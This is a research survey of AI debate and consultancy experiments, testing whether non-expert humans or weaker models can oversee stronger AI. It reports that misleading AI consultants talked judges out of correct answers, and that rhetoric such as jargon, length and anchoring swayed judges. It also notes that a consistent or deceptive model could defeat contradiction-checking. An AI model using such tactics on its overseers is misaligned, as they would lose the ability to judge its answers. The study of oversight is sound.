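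The judges' explanations show how they managed without any programming knowledge. One worked through the calculation by hand. Others looked for contradictions, or grew suspicious when a model would not explain its answer. One adviser wrote that 14 is less than 5. Another justified its count of the sentences beginning with "I" in the text "Hello world" with a metaphorical reading of the code. The judges could spot such errors and evasions using arithmetic, patience and some experience of evasive people.

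The five judges were much worse at searching. They ran between 0.8 and 2.3 searches per session on average, and several times searched only for a variable name that the programmer had made up, because they did not know which words in the code had a meaning outside it. This was a real effect of missing expertise, and the result would have depended on it if the models had lied well. A judge who cannot look up how a programming language works has no defence against a debater who invents a consistent set of false rules. A commenter on the postmortem suggested that judges could ask both models what to search for, and wondered whether these five resembled the people who would judge such debates in future.

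Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot were about the same function. It looks like the standard routine for writing a number in another base, but at each step it subtracts the base instead of dividing by it. As a result, it writes 8 in base 3 as 222 instead of 22. A programmer might notice the altered line immediately, or might recognise the routine and never read the line. No programmers took part, so we don't know whether expertise would have helped or hurt on this question.

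### Weaker models in the judge's place

Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges in the first broad test of debate, which covered nine sets of questions in reading, mathematics, coding, logic, science and images. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Where the judge could not see the source text, debate also beat answering unaided for all the judges except Gemma 7B, the weakest. However, every judge did best when it simply received the text. On tasks with nothing hidden, where the gap was one of ability, the results against answering unaided depended on the judge:

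- Gemma 7B did worse with debate.
- GPT-3.5 did slightly better (p = .037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = .1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no gap to bridge. They consider the two judges between them in strength the most informative, and debate helped these little or not at all. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that debates between copies of GPT-4 on exam questions did not make Claude 2 a more accurate judge. They suspected that it could not weigh up arguments well enough.

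If the same pattern held for people, a protocol might help only overseers within a certain distance of the model. But there are good reasons to doubt that a weak model is a miniature of a human non-expert. Khan and colleagues put people and language models through the same protocols, so their results show how well one predicts the other:

| | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 48% |
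| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The model judge's results correctly predicted that both protocols would help people and that debate would help more. Debate raised accuracy over answering unaided by 28 points for both the model and people. But the model's results greatly underestimated the benefit of consultancy, which raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6. As a result, debate's advantage over consultancy was 22 points for the model and 10 for people. The unaided figure for people comes from a separate batch of questions, so comparisons with it are rougher.

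People and models also made different kinds of errors. The model judges were overconfident, while people judging debates were underconfident. Models gave higher marks to longer arguments and often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. They rated Claude 2.1 as a much more persuasive debater than GPT-3.5, but people judged about equally well with either debater. Kenton and colleagues add that developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so models may be unfamiliar with judging debates. Lawyers, by contrast, regularly work with opposing arguments.

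*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) is a more recent test with nothing hidden from the judges. Its problems come from programming competitions and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning. Computers can check solutions to both, so the researchers needed no experts.

As the previous section described, a critic helped the weaker model judge the stronger one's solutions in three of the five pairings. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability does not explain which three:

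| Solver and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |

The third and fourth pairings worked on the same kind of problem and had gaps of 8.5 and 8.7 points, yet one judge gained 14 points and the other hardly any. (Under a simpler prompt, the 14-point gain fell to 7.3 points, still well above zero.) If an experimenter matched a student and a lawyer to their models by test scores alone, the two could therefore get different results for reasons the scores do not capture, such as how often each checks the critic's claims.

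Jiang and colleagues also used weaker models as judges, on science questions and other expert-level exams. Instead of arguing for fixed answers, their two advisers look for the point on which they disagree and may change their minds. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for standard debate. Their theory explains why the judge's ability might matter less under this protocol. If we ignore some small error terms, it gives:

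accuracy = P(advisers agree on the right answer) + P(advisers still disagree) × q

Here q is the judge's chance of picking the right side when the advisers still disagree. Suppose the advisers agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on a wrong answer 20% of the time and still disagree the other 20%. A student with q = 0.5 would be right 70% of the time, and a lawyer with q = 0.8 would be right 76% of the time. In a standard debate, where the advisers never agree, the same two judges would be right 50% and 80% of the time.

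A result from students would then predict the lawyer's accuracy quite well, but only because the formula assumes that judges almost always accept an answer that the advisers agree on. A lawyer who knew the subject might reject some of these answers when they were wrong. Experiments with students or weak models could not show how often that would happen.

### Who has taken part

None of these experiments put human experts through the protocol that the non-experts used.

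| Study | Judges | Recruitment | Type of gap | Experts tested under the same protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 crowdworkers | Mechanical Turk, with a reading test | 90 seconds with the story | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 freelancers | Upwork, best half of 32 | Five minutes with the story | No |
| Bowman and colleagues | 10 annotators, 8 in the results | Surge AI | Specialist knowledge, or five minutes with a story | No |
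| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, mostly student debaters | New York University | Hidden story | No |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 annotators | Pareto, chosen from 30 | Hidden story | No |
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | 5 non-programmers | Pareto, with experience of judging debates | Programming skill | No |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 | Prolific, by belief | Prior belief | No |
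| Kenton and colleagues | 4 language models | None | Hidden text, or weaker ability | No people took part |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | 5 language models | None | Weaker ability | No people took part |
| Jiang and colleagues | Weaker language models | None | Weaker ability | No people took part |

Most of the human judges had passed a test or selection round, and several groups practised for weeks, so they are not typical members of the public. They may be closer to professional annotators than the word "non-expert" suggests, but they are still far less expert than lawyers or engineers working in their own field.

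### When models pass the experts

Sandwiching works only while experts outperform the model. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues could choose tasks on which human specialists succeeded and the models of the time failed. Khan and colleagues tried debates on GPQA, a set of difficult questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4 could answer fewer than 40% of the questions, and as a debater it lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively for either side.

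GPQA was once too hard for the debaters, but within about two years it had become so easy for models that experts no longer had a clear lead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists broad knowledge tests and graduate-level science among the tasks at which frontier and open-weight models now succeed, and says models rival the best humans wherever a computer can check the answer. When its researchers looked for suitable benchmarks, most either had unreliable answer keys or were saturated, meaning that models already scored close to the maximum.

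A task may only ever be usable for a short period, when the models know enough to argue well but the experts still know more. The New York University researchers found no such middle ground in their coding questions, where the models went from refusing to defend wrong answers to making mistakes about right ones.

In May 2026, AI models still failed at some very hard problems with checkable answers. The best models in that study solved a little over 60% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though their developers have since released stronger models. These puzzles test abstract reasoning and aren't part of any profession's work, so there is no obvious group of experts to oversee the model.

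Experts are more likely to keep a useful lead over models in open-ended work, such as designing an experiment, choosing a research idea or writing fiction. Developers still rely heavily on expert labels for this work. But experts disagree about it, and there is no answer key to show who is right. A researcher would have to measure how closely non-experts matched an expert panel's opinion, and would need separate evidence that the panel's opinion was better than the model's.

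Researchers can still use the sandwiching design if they choose an older model that experts still outperform. However, an older model may make different mistakes from a current one, and those mistakes may be easier to catch.

Researchers can also choose tasks whose answers don't depend on expert judgment. For example, running a program shows its output, and reading a story answers most questions about its plot. The answers still need careful checking. Debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment rated about one question in eight as ambiguous or wrongly marked, which would limit even a perfect reader to about 92.5% accuracy. If the answer key is reliable, experts no longer have to outperform the model, so they can serve as the overseers. Professional programmers could judge debates about competition problems they can't solve, and a computer could then mark their verdicts.

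## When participants defer to the model

A participant can score well in an oversight experiment by deferring to the model, which means accepting an answer because the model gave it, without checking it. If the model is right three-quarters of the time, a participant who accepts all its answers will also be right three-quarters of the time. That score mostly measures the model's accuracy rather than the participant's skill, and it would change with a different model. An expert might defer less, or on different questions.

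### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues reported one of the most encouraging results for a simple protocol. Five annotators from Surge AI answered MMLU exam questions, and another five answered QuALITY questions about stories, with five minutes for each question. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 alone. When working with the model, they could chat with it however they liked and restart the conversation whenever they suspected a mistake. Surge paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

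| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either did alone. The expert figure for MMLU is the test creators' guess at how a committee of experts would do. The expert figure for QuALITY comes from people who had unlimited time to read the story.

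Working with the model also made participants more confident, and on MMLU it made them overconfident. Their confidence there rose from 54% to 80%, and the typical gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 6 to 12 percentage points. When the four participants' combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right 81% of the time. On QuALITY the gap shrank from 17 points to 7, perhaps because participants could check the model's claims against the story.

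After each question, the researchers revealed the correct answer so that participants could see which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone overseeing a frontier system would not be given the correct answers, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that revealing them removed one of the main difficulties of the real task. The feedback may not have helped much, though, since participants' accuracy averaged only 0.7% higher in the second half of their work with the model than in the first.

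### The two best participants

The table leaves out the best participant in each group. One scored 84% on MMLU working alone, and the researchers describe them as unusually good at trivia. The other scored 89% on QuALITY working alone, and the researchers describe them as unusually good at speed-reading. The researchers could not completely rule out cheating.

Only these two participants came close to the published estimates for experts. Everyone answered the assisted questions first, so both must have worked with the model before their unaided scores disqualified them. The published results also omit their assisted answers.

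If the MMLU participant knew 79% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, they would score 84% alone. If they kept the answers they knew and took the model's answer on the rest, they would score 91%. But if the model's explanations also led them to abandon one in ten of the answers they knew, they would score 83%, slightly worse than alone. The published results are compatible with either outcome.

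Excluding these two participants may also make the average benefit look more general than it is. A person who scores 84% alone can gain at most 16 points, which is less than the 18 points the other four gained on average. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help. Reweighting the results toward experts would require an estimate for the people most like them, which the experiment doesn't have. Even if these two had been included, skill at trivia would be an imperfect stand-in for professional training.

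### Answering what they knew

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts of these conversations. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one (p = .013). They were most accurate when they sent none. On QuALITY, the number of messages made no difference. A longer version of the paper (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found both patterns again in data from a replication with a stronger model.

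"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" suggests that MMLU participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. With this strategy, a person and a model can do better together than either would alone, even if the person cannot tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. The strategy would not have worked on QuALITY, because no participant knew the stories in advance.

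However, we would see the same message counts if participants had questioned the model carefully whenever they found a question hard. Hard questions would then lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. Participants also restarted the conversation twice per MMLU question on average, which is a lot of effort for someone who accepts the first answer. Comparing participants' final answers with the model's first answers would be a more direct test of deference.

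### The arithmetic of deference

A simple calculation, which is only an illustration, shows how far this strategy could explain the MMLU result. Suppose an overseer overrides the model on a share k of the questions and is right on a share c of those. On the other questions, the overseer defers. If the model is right with probability m on every question, then:

accuracy of the pair = kc + (1 − k)m

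gain over the model alone = k(c − m)

Participants working alone scored 57.2% on four-option questions. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would get this score, since 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57, so k is 0.43. If participants were always right when they thought they knew the answer, c is 1, and the pair should score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%. The observed score was 75.4%.

The match is striking, but it does not prove that participants behaved this way. With only 100 questions in each condition, chance could easily move the figures by several points. The calculation also depends on assumptions that are probably wrong in opposite directions:

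- The model was probably more accurate on the questions that people knew, because some questions are easier for everyone. If it was right on 70% of those, it must have been right on only 48% of the others, and deference would give the pair 70%. Participants would then have needed some real skill to reach 75.4%.
- Participants could get better answers than the model gave to a bare question, for instance by asking it to reason step by step. If they deferred to answers as good as those from the best prompting, the pair would score 80%. Participants would then have done worse than the strategy allows.

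For QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72.0%, compared with the observed 76.8%. That difference could also be due to chance, but it fits the idea that participants did more than defer to the model when they had a text to check.

If deference explains the MMLU result, the benefit will shrink as models improve. The table shows how many percentage points overseers gain or lose relative to the model alone, depending on how often they override it and how often they are right when they do.

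| Overseer | Model right 57.2% of the time | Model right 80% | Model right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert, k = 0.43, c = 1 | +18 | +9 | +2 |
| Non-expert, k = 0.43, c = 0.9 | +14 | +4 | −2 |
| Expert, k = 0.87, c = 1 | +37 | +17 | +4 |
| Expert, k = 0.87, c = 0.9 | +29 | +9 | −4 |

The expert's k of 0.87 comes from applying the same correction for guessing to a score of 90%. An expert who is right on only 90% of the questions they feel sure about would improve a weak model far more than a non-expert would. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same expert would lower the pair's accuracy by about 4 points. An equally fallible non-expert would lower it by half as much, because they would override the model half as often.

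Whether the pair beats the model depends on whether c is greater than m, and expertise makes the gain or loss larger. A test of non-experts with a weak model would therefore correctly predict that the pair beats the model when experts use that same model, but its prediction could be wrong for experts who use a strong one. The expert would still do better with the model than alone, because the pair would score 91%, compared with about 82% for an expert who worked alone and guessed whenever they were unsure.

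### Fixing and spoiling answers

The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate on the answers an overseer overrides and the ones they accept. But a good overseer would override it mainly where it is wrong. For example, if a model gets 95 out of 100 questions right, an overseer who fixes four of the five wrong answers and spoils two of the right ones raises the score to 97. The overseer has to recognise bad answers to do this, which is the skill that scalable oversight is supposed to provide.

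Recchia and colleagues tested whether conversation gives people this skill when they have little relevant knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model, GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. The researchers taught participants the methods that had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as restarting the conversation to look for contradictions.

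Participants who only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly worse than the model alone (p = .003). Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model (p = .37).

The longer version of the paper contains enough detail to separate the answers that participants fixed from the ones they spoiled. Each participant received one question that the model had answered wrongly and three that it had answered rightly. Across both groups:

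| Model's direct answer | Questions | Participant ended with the right answer | Participant did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 192 | 72 | 120 |
| Right | 576 | about 473 | about 103 |

Participants corrected 72 of the model's wrong answers but changed about 103 of its right answers to wrong ones, which accounts for the overall fall of 4 points. They had some skill at spotting errors, since they departed from 38% of the model's wrong answers and only 18% of its right ones. But the model gave three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so participants still introduced more errors than they fixed.

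Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations behind the corrected answers. In 40 of them, participants found contradictions in the model's claims or combined its replies to work out the right answer. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was wrong but consistent, or competent at deception.

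An expert would probably find more errors, but would also disagree with the model more often. To predict an expert's effect, we would need to know how many of the model's wrong answers they correct and how many of its right answers they change to wrong ones. We cannot get either number from a non-expert's overall accuracy, and two groups with the same accuracy could differ greatly on both.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

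The main experiment gave participants more time and let them check the model's claims. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers on Upwork who had all completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. In one question, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed by one word.

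For each question, the procedure had four steps:

1. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct.
2. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The researchers told them only that it was right most of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model.
3. They revised their estimates.
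4. They spent about 20 minutes researching online, without using AI, and gave their final estimates.

Participants who received the list were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that was not significant (p = .19). The model alone was right 75% of the time. In this experiment, participants researched each question for 20 minutes and were no more accurate than if they had deferred to the model.

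Participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and again after researching it. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. When they found nothing that contradicted the answer, many took that as confirmation. One person who couldn't settle a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". In the second wave of the experiment, participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

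Some increase in confidence can be reasonable. Suppose that 20 minutes of research has a 30% chance of exposing a wrong answer and never contradicts a right one. A person who starts out 75% confident and finds no contradiction should become 81% confident. A person who finds one should drop to zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to 57%. Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Either they gave too much weight to evidence that supported part of the model's answer, or the material they found online was misleading on those 12 questions.

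The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. It differs slightly from automation bias, a readiness to assume that a machine is right, which also affects radiologists. An expert's knowledge might help against either bias. Specialists judged that, when the model was wrong, only 39% of the research questions it suggested would be likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A surgeon could presumably tell which suggestions about surgery were worth following. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker when expert judges make evaluation easier.

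Their data provide little evidence about this possibility. Including those in a small comparison group, 16 participants reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, counting students. Neither kind of experience significantly predicted how much probability participants gave to the correct answer. But the analysis tested for an effect of medical experience across all 48 questions, including those on law and Lojban, so even a large advantage on the surgery questions would have been hard to detect.

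More suggestive evidence comes from Recchia and colleagues' comparison group of ten people, who researched the same questions without seeing any answer from the model. They averaged 73% correct, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 and 6 in the two main groups. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers.

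If seeing the model's answers had made no difference, the chance of the top two of these 116 people both being among the ten would be less than 1%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and nobody had planned this comparison, so it is only a clue. But it fits the idea that deference pulls everyone towards the model's accuracy, helping the weakest participants and holding back the strongest. If so, seeing the model's answer first could reduce experts' accuracy the most.

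These results also suggest open consultancy with a frontier model as a demanding baseline for other protocols. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol had helped human judges do better than this baseline. Most debate experiments use ordinary consultancy instead, where judges who defer do no better than chance. Recchia and colleagues did not test debate over several rounds, so their null results are not evidence against it.

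### When the AI is better than the person

Research on human–AI collaboration offers a much larger set of results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each of 370 results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. A positive value meant that the combination did better than the better of the two alone.

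| Which was better alone? | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

People working with AI performed better than people working alone (g = 0.64). But when the AI alone was better than the people alone, the two together performed worse than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

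Cabrera and colleagues ran experiments on several tasks, using the same design and pool of participants. The AI was right 73% of the time in each task. People on their own were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and 81% at identifying birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% on birds, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

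The preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues fits the same pattern, since participants started well behind the model and made its answers worse. Bowman and colleagues' QuALITY result is an exception. The model scored about 11 points higher than participants alone, yet participants working with the model beat the model alone by almost 18 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues also recorded whether participants were experts and whether they were crowdworkers. Neither made a significant difference to the effect of combining people with AI. The study's preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), estimated the average effect at −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

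This gives some support to the relational reading, which says that the gap between the person and the AI matters more than the person's profession. If that is right, experts who are worse than a frontier model at a task will tend to make its answers worse, much as non-experts did with weaker models. However, the experts and non-experts were mostly in different experiments, with different tasks and AI systems. Doctors reading scans and crowdworkers judging hotel reviews could show the same average effect for unrelated reasons. The estimates are also uncertain by 0.2 to 0.3 in either direction, so a moderate difference between experts and non-experts could go undetected.

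The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and about 90% of the results come from tasks in which participants chose among options or gave a number. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. These are good conditions for studying deference, but most of the evidence predates the long written answers that experts now have to check.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a later reanalysis of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis, suggests that how researchers ran the experiments also mattered. Only 10 of the papers had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The average effect was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

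The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. The average effect was +0.30 for explanations with feedback and −0.31 for those without. Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people learn when an explanation indicates a reliable answer. No experiment in the set compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after every question, whereas Recchia and colleagues did not. This difference might help explain why the first study found large gains and the second found none. Accuracy barely improved over the course of Bowman and colleagues' experiment, but participants could have learned most of what they needed from the first few answers.

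Experts overseeing a frontier model will often lack such feedback. Although an engineer may see a program crash within minutes, a lawyer who approves a faulty clause may not learn of the mistake until a dispute years later.

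## How arguments and prior beliefs move judges

A judge in a debate can't simply defer to the model, because the two advisers contradict each other. The verdict depends on how the arguments affect the judge, and a lawyer might react differently from a student for three reasons:

- Prior belief: A judge who already has a view may demand stronger evidence from the debater who opposes it.
- Recognising a flaw: When a debater points out an error, the judge still has to see that it is one. Anyone can spot an arithmetic mistake, but it may take a lawyer to see that a precedent doesn't apply.
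- Sensitivity to style: Length, jargon and the order of the arguments may sway a judge without adding evidence. Even a debater whose claims are all correct can choose which to present and how to frame them, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out.

Each of these can change how often judges correct their wrong answers and how often they abandon their right ones. Suppose a judge starts out right on a share a of the questions. After hearing the arguments, the judge corrects a share f of the wrong answers and abandons a share s of the right ones. Then:

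change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − as

Two experiments recorded judges' answers both before and after the arguments, so we can calculate f and s for their participants.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, covers 507 decisions by non-experts on ten scientific and technical topics. For each topic, participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably exceed the speed of sound. Roughly half believed the false statement. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Finally, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between the specific statements again.

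The 507 decisions come from five conditions, and the main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), with 19 people switching from the wrong answer to the right one and four switching from right to wrong. Among 80 other people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points after debate.

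The 92 judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, but they did not change their minds at random. After a debate, they corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned 11% of their right ones. After a consultancy, they corrected 41% of their wrong answers and abandoned 44% of their right ones.

People who held the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and people who held the true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. With so few people in each group, neither change is statistically significant on its own. Both groups corrected about a third of their wrong answers (13 of 36 and 6 of 18, respectively). People with the false belief gained more because they had more wrong answers to correct, not because debate worked better on them.

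The debates may also have made the flaws easy to recognise. The researchers required each debater to argue in line with the matching general statement. In the example above, the debater with the false answer had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and its opponent could reply that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. A judge who had heard of Concorde could recognise this as a strong reply without knowing anything about aviation policy.

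Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. The researchers report that the benefit transfers to related questions, but their evidence does not establish this. The test comparing the final accuracy with chance gives p = 1.0 after adjustment for multiple tests, and the second question may have been easier. The researchers also note that these people ended up about as accurate as those who answered the debated question twice, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

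A panel's accuracy depended heavily on its members' prior beliefs. The researchers grouped people who had read the same debate into panels of three and counted each panel's majority vote. Panels where most members held the true general belief reached 83.3% accuracy, while panels where most held the false belief reached 41.7%.

### When one proxy fails to predict another

The researchers also gave the debates to language models weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 became more accurate, Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to become less accurate, and Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. All three small open models became less accurate, with Gemma-3-4B's accuracy falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

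A researcher who tested only these models would have concluded that debate does little for weaker judges and missed the improvement among people. One explanation is that the models already knew most of the answers. The five proprietary models started between 85% and 93%, which left them little room to improve.

The researchers tried to remove this advantage by instructing models to hold the true or false general belief. They also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13.1% when told to hold false beliefs and fell to 8.1% after debate, while people who really held false beliefs rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have been trying to follow conflicting instructions rather than revising a belief.

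Non-expert people and weaker models both serve as proxies for expert overseers. When debate helps people but harms a model, at most one of them can predict the direction of its effect on experts, and we can't tell which is the closer proxy without experts in the study. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, debate affected a model judge and people in the same direction. That agreement evidently does not extend to questions the model can already answer without the debate, or to those where it is instructed to believe the wrong answer.

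### Debates about contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested beliefs that people are more likely to defend than their beliefs about supersonic aircraft. The researchers screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They then questioned GPT-4o advisers over three rounds and decided again. The advisers could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

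Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. The paper puts more emphasis on debate's advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The advantage differed between the groups because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. This difference between the groups may be due to chance (p = .13).

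The numbers in the two papers give these rates of correcting and abandoning answers:

| Judges | Protocol | Wrong answers corrected (f) | Right answers abandoned (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical topics | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Technical topics | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, mainstream | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | Debate | 46% | 17% |
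| COVID-19, sceptical | Consultancy | 49% | 25% |

Judges corrected about as many of their wrong answers after consultancy as after debate. Debate did better because judges kept more of the right answers they already had. In consultancy, a single adviser arguing for a false answer often talked judges out of a true one, but the opponent in a debate made that harder.

Mainstream beliefs did not protect judges from a misleading consultant. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in 46 of 76 sessions, compared with 25 of 64 for sceptical judges. A judge can agree with the scientific consensus in general without knowing whether a specific claim about masks is true, and a professional outside their specialism might be in a similar position.

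Differences between the judges seriously weaken the comparison between protocols. All 68 people took part in consultancy first. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These more careful and experienced judges might have kept more of their right answers under any protocol. The experiment on technical topics, which did not select judges in this way, shows the same pattern, but with far fewer decisions.

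### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how sensitive judges are to style. The researchers generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Judges saw the debate but not the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side tied its case to facts from the opening (to exploit anchoring), added length, used professional-sounding jargon or relied on logical fallacies.

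Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and moved none away. They therefore tested rhetoric already known to sway a language model, and average rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

After exclusions, 369 people recruited on Prolific each judged one of the 68 debates and could earn a 50-cent bonus for the right verdict. Manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimated effects of the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

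The 8.6 points are an average over manipulation by either side, and the raw figures differ by side. In debates without manipulation, 70.8% of judges chose the side that spoke first. That share was 66.9% when the first speaker used the rhetoric and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The rhetoric seems to have helped only the side that spoke second, although just 72 people judged the debates without manipulation.

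Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, they kept the same order in every version of a story, so the two stories in which that side spoke second may have been harder.

### What experience did for these judges

After giving their verdicts, participants said which side had seemed more biased. Of the 297 who had seen a manipulated debate, only 88 identified the manipulated side. Those 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest (p = .014). Recognising the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

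Those 88 people were about as accurate as the rest (52% compared with 51%). The manipulated side was right in half the debates, so a judge who distrusts jargon will reject some true arguments that contain it.

Experience did not reliably protect judges either. People with a moderate amount of experience judging debates followed the manipulated side more often than people with little or a lot, but this could be chance (p = .077). Judges with more experience were not more accurate. Familiarity with the bias in use was not associated with how often people followed it (odds ratio 1.00, where 1 means no association; 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). People who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who reported little familiarity.

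This is weak evidence about experts, because nobody tested the participants' skill. People usually rate themselves against those they know, so "extensive" experience could mean a few years in a school debating club. If many people misjudge their own skill, a real benefit of skill will look smaller than it is. A general sample from Prolific probably also contains very few people who judge arguments for a living.

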